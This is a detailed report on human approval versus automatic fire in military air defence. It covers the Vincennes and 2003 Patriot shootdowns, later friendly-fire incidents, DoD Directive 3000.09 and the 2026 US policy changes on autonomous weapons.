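David Carlson, the commander of the Sides, was about 18 miles away with a less capable radar. He saw the aircraft climb and detected no fighter radar from it. He concluded that it was no threat or, in Cox's account, that it was an airliner. Two of his crew had also recognised it as a regular commercial flight. But Carlson assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture, so he did not pass on his assessment. He had the same few minutes as Rogers and reached the right answer, but his ship was not under fire and the aircraft was not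 heading for it.

### Whether earlier choices made the window short

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe went further and held Iran mainly responsible. When the findings came out, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, spoke of a "sense of inexorability" in the evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy disciplined nobody. Crist had issued one officer a non-punitive letter of censure, but Carlucci had it withdrawn.

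Cox reports that some Navy officers, including commanders of other ships at the scene, thought Rogers had trapped himself through his own aggressiveness. Several hours earlier, he had taken the Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station, and the squadron commander had countermanded the move. Rogers turned back towards the strait when his helicopter reported gunfire from an Iranian boat, and he entered Iranian waters while pursuing the boats. When Less gave permission to fire on the boats, he did not know that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters. The public version of the investigation left this out. Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, but later admitted that he had been wrong.

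The official findings differ on some of this. Fogarty recorded that the squadron commander gave an order to go north and investigate the boats. The rules of engagement allowed ships to pursue an attacker into Iranian waters while it remained an imminent threat, so whether Rogers broke them depends on whether the boats still posed one.

The critics are right that the ship's position determined how much time the crew had. Crowe himself noted that the Aegis radar normally gives a crew extra time, and that operating close to an airfield removes much of it. At the airliner's speed, every 20 miles further from Bandar Abbas would have given the crew about three more minutes, if the radar still detected the airliner at take-off. Staying out of the gun battle would also have let Rogers watch the aircraft. Neither change would have corrected the false reports unless someone had used the time to check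 them.

The official verdict that Rogers acted reasonably concerns the last few minutes, and it can be correct even if the critics are right about the hours before. Those hours matter more for judging approval, because Rogers and his superiors could still choose where the ship was and what else it was doing. By the time the aircraft was 20 miles away, he could do little about the deadline.

### What the Navy changed

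None of the three officers proposed taking the decision away from the captain, and Fogarty recommended keeping the rules of engagement unchanged. Most proposals in the U.S. Department of Defense report were meant to give the captain better information. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large displays, and an indicator that would follow the selected aircraft automatically, so that nobody could leave it picking up signals from the airport. Crowe suggested showing directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm important reports, especially those that arrived just before the captain was due to fire.

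Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, the Los Angeles Times reported. Fogarty also recommended exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as shooting.

One of Fogarty's proposals would have reduced how often captains had to decide in a hurry whether an ambiguous aircraft was a threat. He recommended that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because he thought crews were unlikely to see an aircraft above that height as a threat.

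Fogarty and Crist both asked for research on stress in warship crews. The Navy later ran a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), on how teams in a ship's combat centre make decisions. It produced training methods and prototype displays meant to help crews weigh the evidence on whether a contact was a threat. Like the changes to Aegis, these kept a person in charge of the decision and were intended to make that person's approval better informed.

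### Would an automatic system have fired?

Whether an automatic system would have treated the airliner as hostile depends on the data it used and the rule people had given it. The Aegis computers showed the aircraft climbing, with a Mode III code, at about 380 knots inside a recognised air corridor. Those data would not have triggered a rule that required a descent or a military code. The ship had one automatic rule for labelling aircraft as assumed enemies, but it applied to very high tracks moving at 1,150 knots or more, which the airliner never approached.

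A system that used the crew's entries might well have fired, because the crew had labelled the aircraft an F-14. A system with a simple rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that came from Iran, kept approaching and ignored warnings might well have fired too, even with no false readings. If the rule had used the 20-mile limit that the Vincennes had announced, the system would have fired about 80 seconds earlier than Rogers did.

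A rule chosen because it spares the airliner does not show that automation is safer, since an attacker could also climb or send a civilian code. Iranian fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 had sent no code, so a rule that waited for a military one would have let them approach. A fair comparison of an automatic system with Rogers would need to count both the attackers each would miss and the airliners each would hit, and one incident cannot provide those counts. The Patriot batteries of 2003, some of which ran in automatic mode, provide more direct evidence.

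## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and approval replaced by a veto

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Patriot is a mobile air-defence system, and each battery has a radar, launchers and a crewed control station. Patriot had a mode in which it would launch unless its operator stopped it, whereas the Vincennes could not launch a missile until its captain turned a key.

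Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. He first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and was the technical lead of the Army's study of how human performance contributed to the shootdowns. The Army's boards of inquiry wrote classified reports, and he quotes short phrases from them. He knows the system very well, but he had warned the Army about its automatic mode in 1992, so he has a position of his own to defend.

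### Patriot's two modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computers identify and rank threatening targets, but the operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the system engages targets by itself unless the operator vetoes the engagement. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an operator can also abort a missile already in flight.

Hawley adds that once the automatic mode was on, operators had few opportunities to influence the computer's choices without stopping an engagement.

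### How automatic fire became the normal setting

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the designers had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. A person would allow it to start, and its computers would then run most of the battle. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where objects are harder to identify and a mistake can kill a friendly crew.

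Some people in the Army nevertheless wanted automatic mode to be the norm for Patriot. Hawley's early studies supported the opposite view. He called the logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but kept it for possible Cold War emergencies. Hawley's letter *Controlling armed robots* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) dates the change to the 1991 Gulf War.

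In that war, Patriot had to defend against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting one takes too many steps in too little time for an operator to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) calls the result a dramatic success. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation later concluded that it had downed no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

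The Army took the war as proof that the automatic mode worked. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew had shot one down. In the following years, Hawley says, the Army gave individual operators less training and put less experienced people in its crews. The rule on automatic engagement had reversed in less than twenty years. By 2002 official guidance told users that it was the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

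The guidance gave a good reason for this: operators have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. But Patriot applied the automatic setting to whatever its computers classified as a missile. An aircraft misclassified as a missile therefore lost the protection of human approval, even though the missile deadline did not apply to it. The Army had evidence that this could happen. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and crews did not learn about it in training.

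### The Tornado on 23 March

Patriot's computers classified the returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. To the Patriot crew, this meant that a missile was about to hit their radar. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's aircrew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

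The crew had little other information. Inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the crew lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shootdown, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, later concluded that the identification system had performed "very poorly" during the war and that batteries had little or no contact with other systems, such as the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft.

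Accounts differ on whether a person approved the launch against the Tornado. Hawley treats both shootdowns as failures of the automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley describes in some detail how the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, so if both accounts are right, the confirmed launch was the one against the Tornado. In that case an uninformed approval killed the Tornado's crew, as one had killed the passengers of Flight 655. With less than 10 seconds and a mistaken label on the screen, the operator would have had about the same chance of deciding correctly whether the system required approval or allowed a veto. In the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues, checking a single object took about that long or longer.

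Soon after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, mistaking it for part of an enemy missile battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot made this misidentification, not the computers on the ground.

### The F/A-18 on 2 April and the order to make launchers ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby rather than switch the system to semi-automatic. The computers could still select targets automatically, but no missile could leave until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

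| Setting | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch |
| Automatic, launchers ready | Launch |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | No launch |
| Automatic, launchers brought from standby to ready | Launch |

The arrangement worked as a kind of approval as long as everyone remembered that making a launcher ready also permitted it to fire. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, and Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, supervising several batteries from the battalion's control post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

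Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it approaches the expected target. In this case there was no missile to hit, and the interceptors found the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White nearby. MIT Technology Review reports that a pair of PAC-3s killed him. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in 1991, suggested to the magazine that signals from nearby Patriot radars could have created false targets. He also thought something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, because they had turned a long way from their predicted course to reach the aircraft.

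The director gave the order that caused the launch, but did not know it was a launch order. The director either had not been told how the batteries were set or had forgotten under pressure. The command that prepared the launchers could also release the missiles, depending on a setting at another control station. A separate command to fire would have let the director prepare the launchers and wait before firing.

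An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it believed there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missile was launched. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18, and he points out that crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board may be right that the information was available, but to use it the director would have had to notice the unintended launch, work out that the track was false and order the missile to abort while it was in flight.

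### Two of eleven engagements

According to Hawley, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, destroying nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Fratricide, the killing or shooting down of one's own or allied forces, therefore made up 18 per cent of the engagements. In his 2017 account he calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which does not quite fit, since Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board counted eight Iraqi missiles shot down and possibly a ninth. If the total was eight, the fratricide rate would be 20 per cent.

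This figure is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target. It is not the chance that Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft in its view, because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked but did not fire on. Eleven engagements are also very few, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

A low error rate per aircraft can still produce a high share of wrong shots if there are many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board's findings suggest that this was the situation in 2003. MIT Technology Review reports that the United States deployed 40 batteries and its allies another 22, which the board considered too many because intelligence had overestimated Iraq's forces. The board wrote that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles,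 and many coalition aircraft were flying.

### What the inquiries blamed

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain what had made the shootdowns possible. Hawley and his colleagues read the boards' documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They reported two main causes.

One was in the design, where engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. During the system's development and testing, nobody had established exactly which tasks remained for the operator or how reliable the computers and crew would be together. The Army assumed that crews would catch the computers' known classification mistakes, but never tested this.

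The other cause was that crews trusted the system too much. Hawley summarises their culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training rewarded crews for carrying out fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

The Defense Science Board cited too many batteries deployed on too little intelligence, failures of identification and communication, and Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, emphasised that two of the board's main concerns, identifying aircraft and knowing the overall situation, went beyond Patriot. That is true of the missing data from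 other systems, but it does not explain why Patriot turned a false track into a launch, or why its displays and procedures made the mistake hard to catch.

### Why stopping a launch is harder than it looks

An operator with a veto has nothing to do until the machine makes a mistake, but has to be paying attention when it does. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

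An operator who has only a veto gets no request for approval to signal when to look, and may have to find the one doubtful engagement among many that are going well. By then the operator has also lost track of the situation, because the computers have been making the decisions. The Army Research Laboratory found that people in this position are slower to notice something abnormal and need longer to take over. That delay leaves less time to stop the missile.

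The operator also needs a reason to intervene. An operator whose approval is required can prevent a launch simply by being unsure what the object is, but one who has only a veto must be sure enough to overrule the computer, and may be responsible for the deaths that follow if the object is a real missile. Patriot crews had learned that the system was reliable, and nobody had taught them where it tended to go wrong. The operator must also know which mode every part of the system is in, as the F/A-18 case shows.

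Hawley concludes that it is unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably. He argues that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control. The same can be true in semi-automatic mode if the crew agrees to everything the computer recommends. The evidence from 2003 therefore doesn't show that requiring approval would have saved both aircraft. It would probably have helped the F/A-18, because the director wanted to wait and the system would not have fired without a separate decision.

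### The Navy's use of Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system can also work automatically. Kahn and colleagues find its functions very similar to Patriot's. Both systems can identify targets automatically. They can recommend an engagement and leave the decision to a person, or fire by themselves on targets that meet set conditions. The Army and Navy organised the people around these functions very differently.

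The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews in fixed drills, while the Navy preferred to have people decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The crew can also turn on automatic functions one at a time, such as sending identification queries only within a chosen area. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might not be working properly. Patriot crews before 2003 heard much less about their system's faults.

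The same manual told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Distrust of the equipment did not always make crews slower to fire. The Vincennes crew was trained to make its own decisions, and the ship's computer had the right altitude, but the crew still got it wrong. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. There have been too few accidents under either approach to show which one causes fewer.

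After 2003 the Army moved towards the Navy's arrangement. It tested a fire coordination centre for each Patriot battalion, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, the centre would take over firing decisions from the small crews in the control vans. Hawley quotes the reasoning that it was "no longer viable" for two people in a van to conduct engagements. It was not yet clear whether the larger team could understand the situation better without taking too long to decide.

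### How approval came back

The Air Force had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, and after the second shootdown it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units could then fire only with specific approval from the Air Force's controlling authority. This moved approval from the battery to people elsewhere, who could have a wider view of friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in January 2017, and the Air Force retained authority over every Patriot shot.

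The Army also restored approval in the machine. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), another article by Hawley, describes a feature called Weapon Safe. When it is on, operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as keeping launchers on standby, without the drawbacks of that improvised solution. Hawley thought the Army was backing away from fully automatic use, "albeit slowly".

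The Army had given up human approval because ballistic missiles left too little time for it. The military brought approval back once the harm from automatic mistakes became visible, even though missiles were no slower in April 2003 than in March. Speed had therefore not made approval impossible.

Consent alone did not ensure that approvals were informed. The Army changed its training to include cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Trainees still spent too little time in the job to become experts. In 2017, he wrote that similar mistakes continued to occur in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

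### Is approval practical against ballistic missiles?

Hawley objects that the Air Force's restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask another organisation for permission. A large attack could also overwhelm operators who try to decide each case, so Hawley accepts a high level of automation in large attacks.

The rest of the war did not test his objection, because no more ballistic missiles came that Patriot needed to shoot down. Patriot did not launch again. The restriction prevented further mistakes by preventing launches, but nobody learned whether the Air Force would have approved necessary launches in time.

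The objection is strongest against approval by a distant authority. Weapon Safe requires consent from the crew already watching the target, without a call to the Air Force. That may leave enough time against a single missile that the radar detects early, but not against many at once. The crew can often watch a returning aircraft for longer than a ballistic missile, and shooting the aircraft down by mistake kills the people aboard. Requiring approval for aircraft and allowing automatic fire at ballistic missiles would seem to address both the lack of time and the risk of killing friendly aircrew.

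But such a rule depends on the computer's ability to tell the two apart. It would not have saved White, because Patriot had identified its target as a ballistic missile. Limits set in advance would therefore need to use more than the computer's label. They could, for example, allow automatic fire only during a warned attack and within an area that friendly aircraft had left. The crew would then need no extra seconds, and a false track at any other time would not cause a launch.

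Hawley's account does not show whether the restriction remained in force after 2017. The conditions that made it low-risk in 2003 have changed in the region. During the American war with Iran in 2026, Kuwait came under attack from aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones in the same period, so either waiting or firing too soon could lead to deaths.

### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Both crew members ejected safely, New Lines Magazine reports. The Patriot system had also misclassified aircraft as missiles in 2003. The magazine doesn't describe how the ship's controls were set, so readers can't tell from its account whether an approval or a veto failed.

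In a larger incident on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US military's regional command, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). To many people, that wording suggested a ground-based missile battery, and New Lines Magazine connected the incident to the dangers of AI.

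Later reports suggested that a pilot was responsible. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, on the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot shot down all three F-15s. An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were on high alert in airspace crowded with aircraft, missiles and drones.

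These reports rest on unnamed sources, and investigators had not finished their work when the reports appeared. If they are right, the case is evidence about approval, because a pilot had to decide to fire. It would then resemble the Vincennes case more than the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, because a person who expected an attack acted on a wrong identification. The investigators were examining whether the aircraft's identification signals had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the Americans' planned routes and whether the two sides could talk to each other. The Defense Science Board had also found identification and communication failures in the 2003 shootdowns, and switching Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic would not have fixed either problem.

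## Military rules on automatic fire and nuclear launch

For decades, armed forces have let some weapons fire without a person approving each shot. A commander decides beforehand what the weapon may shoot at, where and for how long, and then switches it on. Leaders may also have only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, yet governments have kept human approval for that decision. A short decision window therefore doesn't by itself determine which form of control a military will choose.

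### What a commander sets beforehand

The Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. The C-RAM gun is its land version. The Phalanx has a range of only about 1.5 km, which a missile covers in 5 seconds at 300 m/s and in less than 2 seconds at 900 m/s. Even at the slower speed, the crew would have less time than the volunteers in Kaza and colleagues' radar experiment needed to classify one object. The gun's radar can detect missiles beyond this range, but a crew that began to examine a missile only when it came within range would probably finish too late.

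The crew therefore makes its decisions before any missile appears. The controls differ from one system to another, but they generally cover five matters.

| Setting | What the crew decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Which kinds of object the weapon may engage | The computer puts an aircraft in the wrong class |
| Speed | The slowest and fastest objects that count as threats | A friendly jet flies within the range |
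| Direction | Whether the object must be on course to hit the ship | A friendly aircraft flies straight towards the ship |
| Zone | The distances and bearings at which the weapon may fire | Another ship lies behind the target |
| Period | When automatic fire is on | The crew switches it on too early or too late |

Phalanx does not ask an aircraft for an identification code, so it depends heavily on speed and direction. Aegis gives a crew more settings, and Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how the crew combines them into rules. In most Aegis modes, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that meets the active rules unless somebody stops it, and a physical switch can block all launches.

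Two incidents show how much depends on when a crew allows the gun to fire. When Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, although nobody can know whether it would have stopped them. In a 1996 exercise, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. The destroyer's crew had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range of fire. Both airmen ejected and survived.

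Preset limits suit this kind of defence because few harmless objects fly fast and low towards a warship in wartime, and the commander is on the ship and can see when conditions change. Limits become less reliable when a weapon travels far from the person who set them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, because the commander chose the tanks as a group and that group no longer exists.

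### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on such weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central standard is that a weapon's design must allow its users "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

This standard does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive, as quoted by Just Security, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an ...". It regulates such weapons but does not ban them. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgement varies with the setting. Just Security lists the weapon's function, the ways it might fail and the time available among the relevant factors. The flexibility is reasonable for a policy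 that covers both a ship's gun and a long-range drone, but it makes the standard hard to enforce, since two officials can disagree about what is appropriate and the text does not resolve the disagreement.

The more concrete duties concern preparation. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. The Patriot director whose order released a missile by mistake in 2003 did not know this division. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

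Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the forces receive it. These officials approve a type of weapon for a type of use, often years before anyone fires it, so their approval sets limits on its use but does not authorize individual shots.

Weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from this review if they defend bases or vessels with people on them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for one decision, and a saturation attack brings more targets than the crew can examine. The exemption is therefore closely tied to cases where approval would fail because the decision window is too short or review capacity is too limited.

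These weapons are exempt only from the directive's senior review, though popular summaries sometimes treat them as exempt from the whole directive. The directive's requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review still apply. An operator must also supervise the weapon. In practice this means the operator has a veto, which has the weaknesses that the Patriot shootdowns exposed.

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it offers no rule for software that cuts off an intruder.

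### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and made only administrative changes to it in 2017. The 2023 revision kept the central standard word for word but changed several related rules.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Central standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same |
| Bounds on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
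| What testing and training must achieve | They must "ensure" that weapons work as expected | They must give "sufficient confidence" of it |
| Targets for exempt supervised weapons | Any except humans | "Materiel targets", meaning equipment |
| What those weapons may defend | Crewed bases, and crewed vehicles or vessels from on board | The same, also from another location over a network, plus uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
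| AI | No separate rules | The department's ethical principles for AI, including the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves |

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news article, said the core of the revised directive "remains unchanged". The standard is the same, and an added limit on area makes one rule stricter, but the exemption from senior review is wider. In 2012 it covered supervised weapons that protected people from attacks too fast or too numerous for a human response. The 2023 text adds supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor saturating. A commander could therefore have time to approve each shot and still use a weapon that had skipped the senior review.

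The word "materiel" also protects fewer people than it may seem to, because a crewed aircraft is equipment. The restriction would apparently not have stopped a supervised battery from firing on the Tornado or the F/A-18 in 2003.

Officials can also waive some of the rules. The 2012 text allowed the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review's requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The committees can therefore review the rule-makers' decision only after it has taken effect.

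### Control over the whole targeting process

Two studies differ on whether people can keep enough control of a weapon mostly through decisions they make beforehand.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), as well as accidents including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a smaller but harder job, supervising complex computers they may not fully understand and judging within seconds whether to trust them. In their view, militaries have gradually come to accept having a person at the console as adequate human control, without ever debating it in public. Their evidence comes from public sources and is strongest on accidents, so it cannot show how often operators supervised such systems successfully.

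Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, similarly argues in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that a person at the trigger does not guarantee a good result. He says the debate on autonomous weapons has concentrated too much on the decision to pull the trigger. People also influence the use of force when they collect intelligence, choose and check targets, write the rules of engagement, decide where to place a weapon and review earlier strikes. Better work at these earlier stages can prevent mistakes that the person at the trigger would miss.

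The Vincennes case supports Lewis's argument, because earlier choices about the ship's position and the labelling of aircraft did much to shape the captain's decision. A more recent case does too. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. A person asked to approve it would have had little reason to refuse if they saw the same outdated label. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could help catch such errors, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine.

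The weakness of Lewis's approach is that if any earlier decision counts as control, nearly every weapon is controlled, because people made decisions about it at some stage. Under a stricter test, a weapon would count as controlled only if somebody at an earlier stage could have foreseen the kind of mistake that occurred and had the authority to prevent it. In the Patriot case, the Army could have foreseen the mistake because its own tests had revealed the problem. Bode and Watts's concern remains even with good preparation, since a crew expected to stop an unforeseen mistake still needs the time and knowledge to do so.

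### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers how the American armed forces choose what to attack. It is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it. The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's syndicated copy of Bloomberg's report.

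The sentence appears in a new chapter about the future and does not authorise anyone to field such a system. The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. But the doctrine's reason for considering such systems is broader than the reason for the directive's original exemption, which was for attacks already on their way to a ship or base. The doctrine cites the general pace of war and what rivals may build. This is a race deadline, and it could apply to attack as well as defence.

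Pentagon officials have answered such concerns by insisting that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In June one official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 itself maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's policy section contains no such requirement, and the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further operator input once activated. The statement can be true only if activating a weapon counts as being in the loop. By that standard a Phalanx on automatic also has a human in the loop, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether a person approves the shot.

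The official who spoke to Bloomberg said more specifically that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This describes current practice, which can be stricter than the rule. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone. Its American maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to engage. A military that uses a drone in this way could replace approval with a veto by changing its operating procedures, perhaps without buying new equipment.

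### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year.

It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the 90-day deadline. Just Security described the update as pending during that period, and later coverage of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous forces does not mention a new text. This is only weak evidence that the deadline was missed, since the department could have issued an update with little publicity. Until a new version is public, outsiders cannot establish whether the Pentagon has kept the standard of human judgement.

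The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to keep systems controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A veto or later review would satisfy that definition, which does not require approval before each action. The public text sets no standard for human judgement over the use of force, though the order also provides for a classified annex.

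The memorandum is also meant to prevent suppliers from disabling or restricting AI systems that the military depends on. This followed a dispute in which Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon uses, insisted that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order and asked how a new directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an enemy could deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon in the hope of getting the host country to expel American forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to value reliability, but also thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about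 force into law.

### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a law in its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and specify more of what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.

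These provisions would strengthen the veto and later review. They would not require approval for conventional weapons, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The near-miss reports could be especially useful because, before the Patriot shootdowns, the Army had only anecdotes about near misses.

Preset limits need thorough testing to be reliable. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking systems in realistic conditions, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

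The draft was a committee proposal that had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. Its language largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As chair, he would be in a stronger position to pursue the rules if the current bill does not include them.

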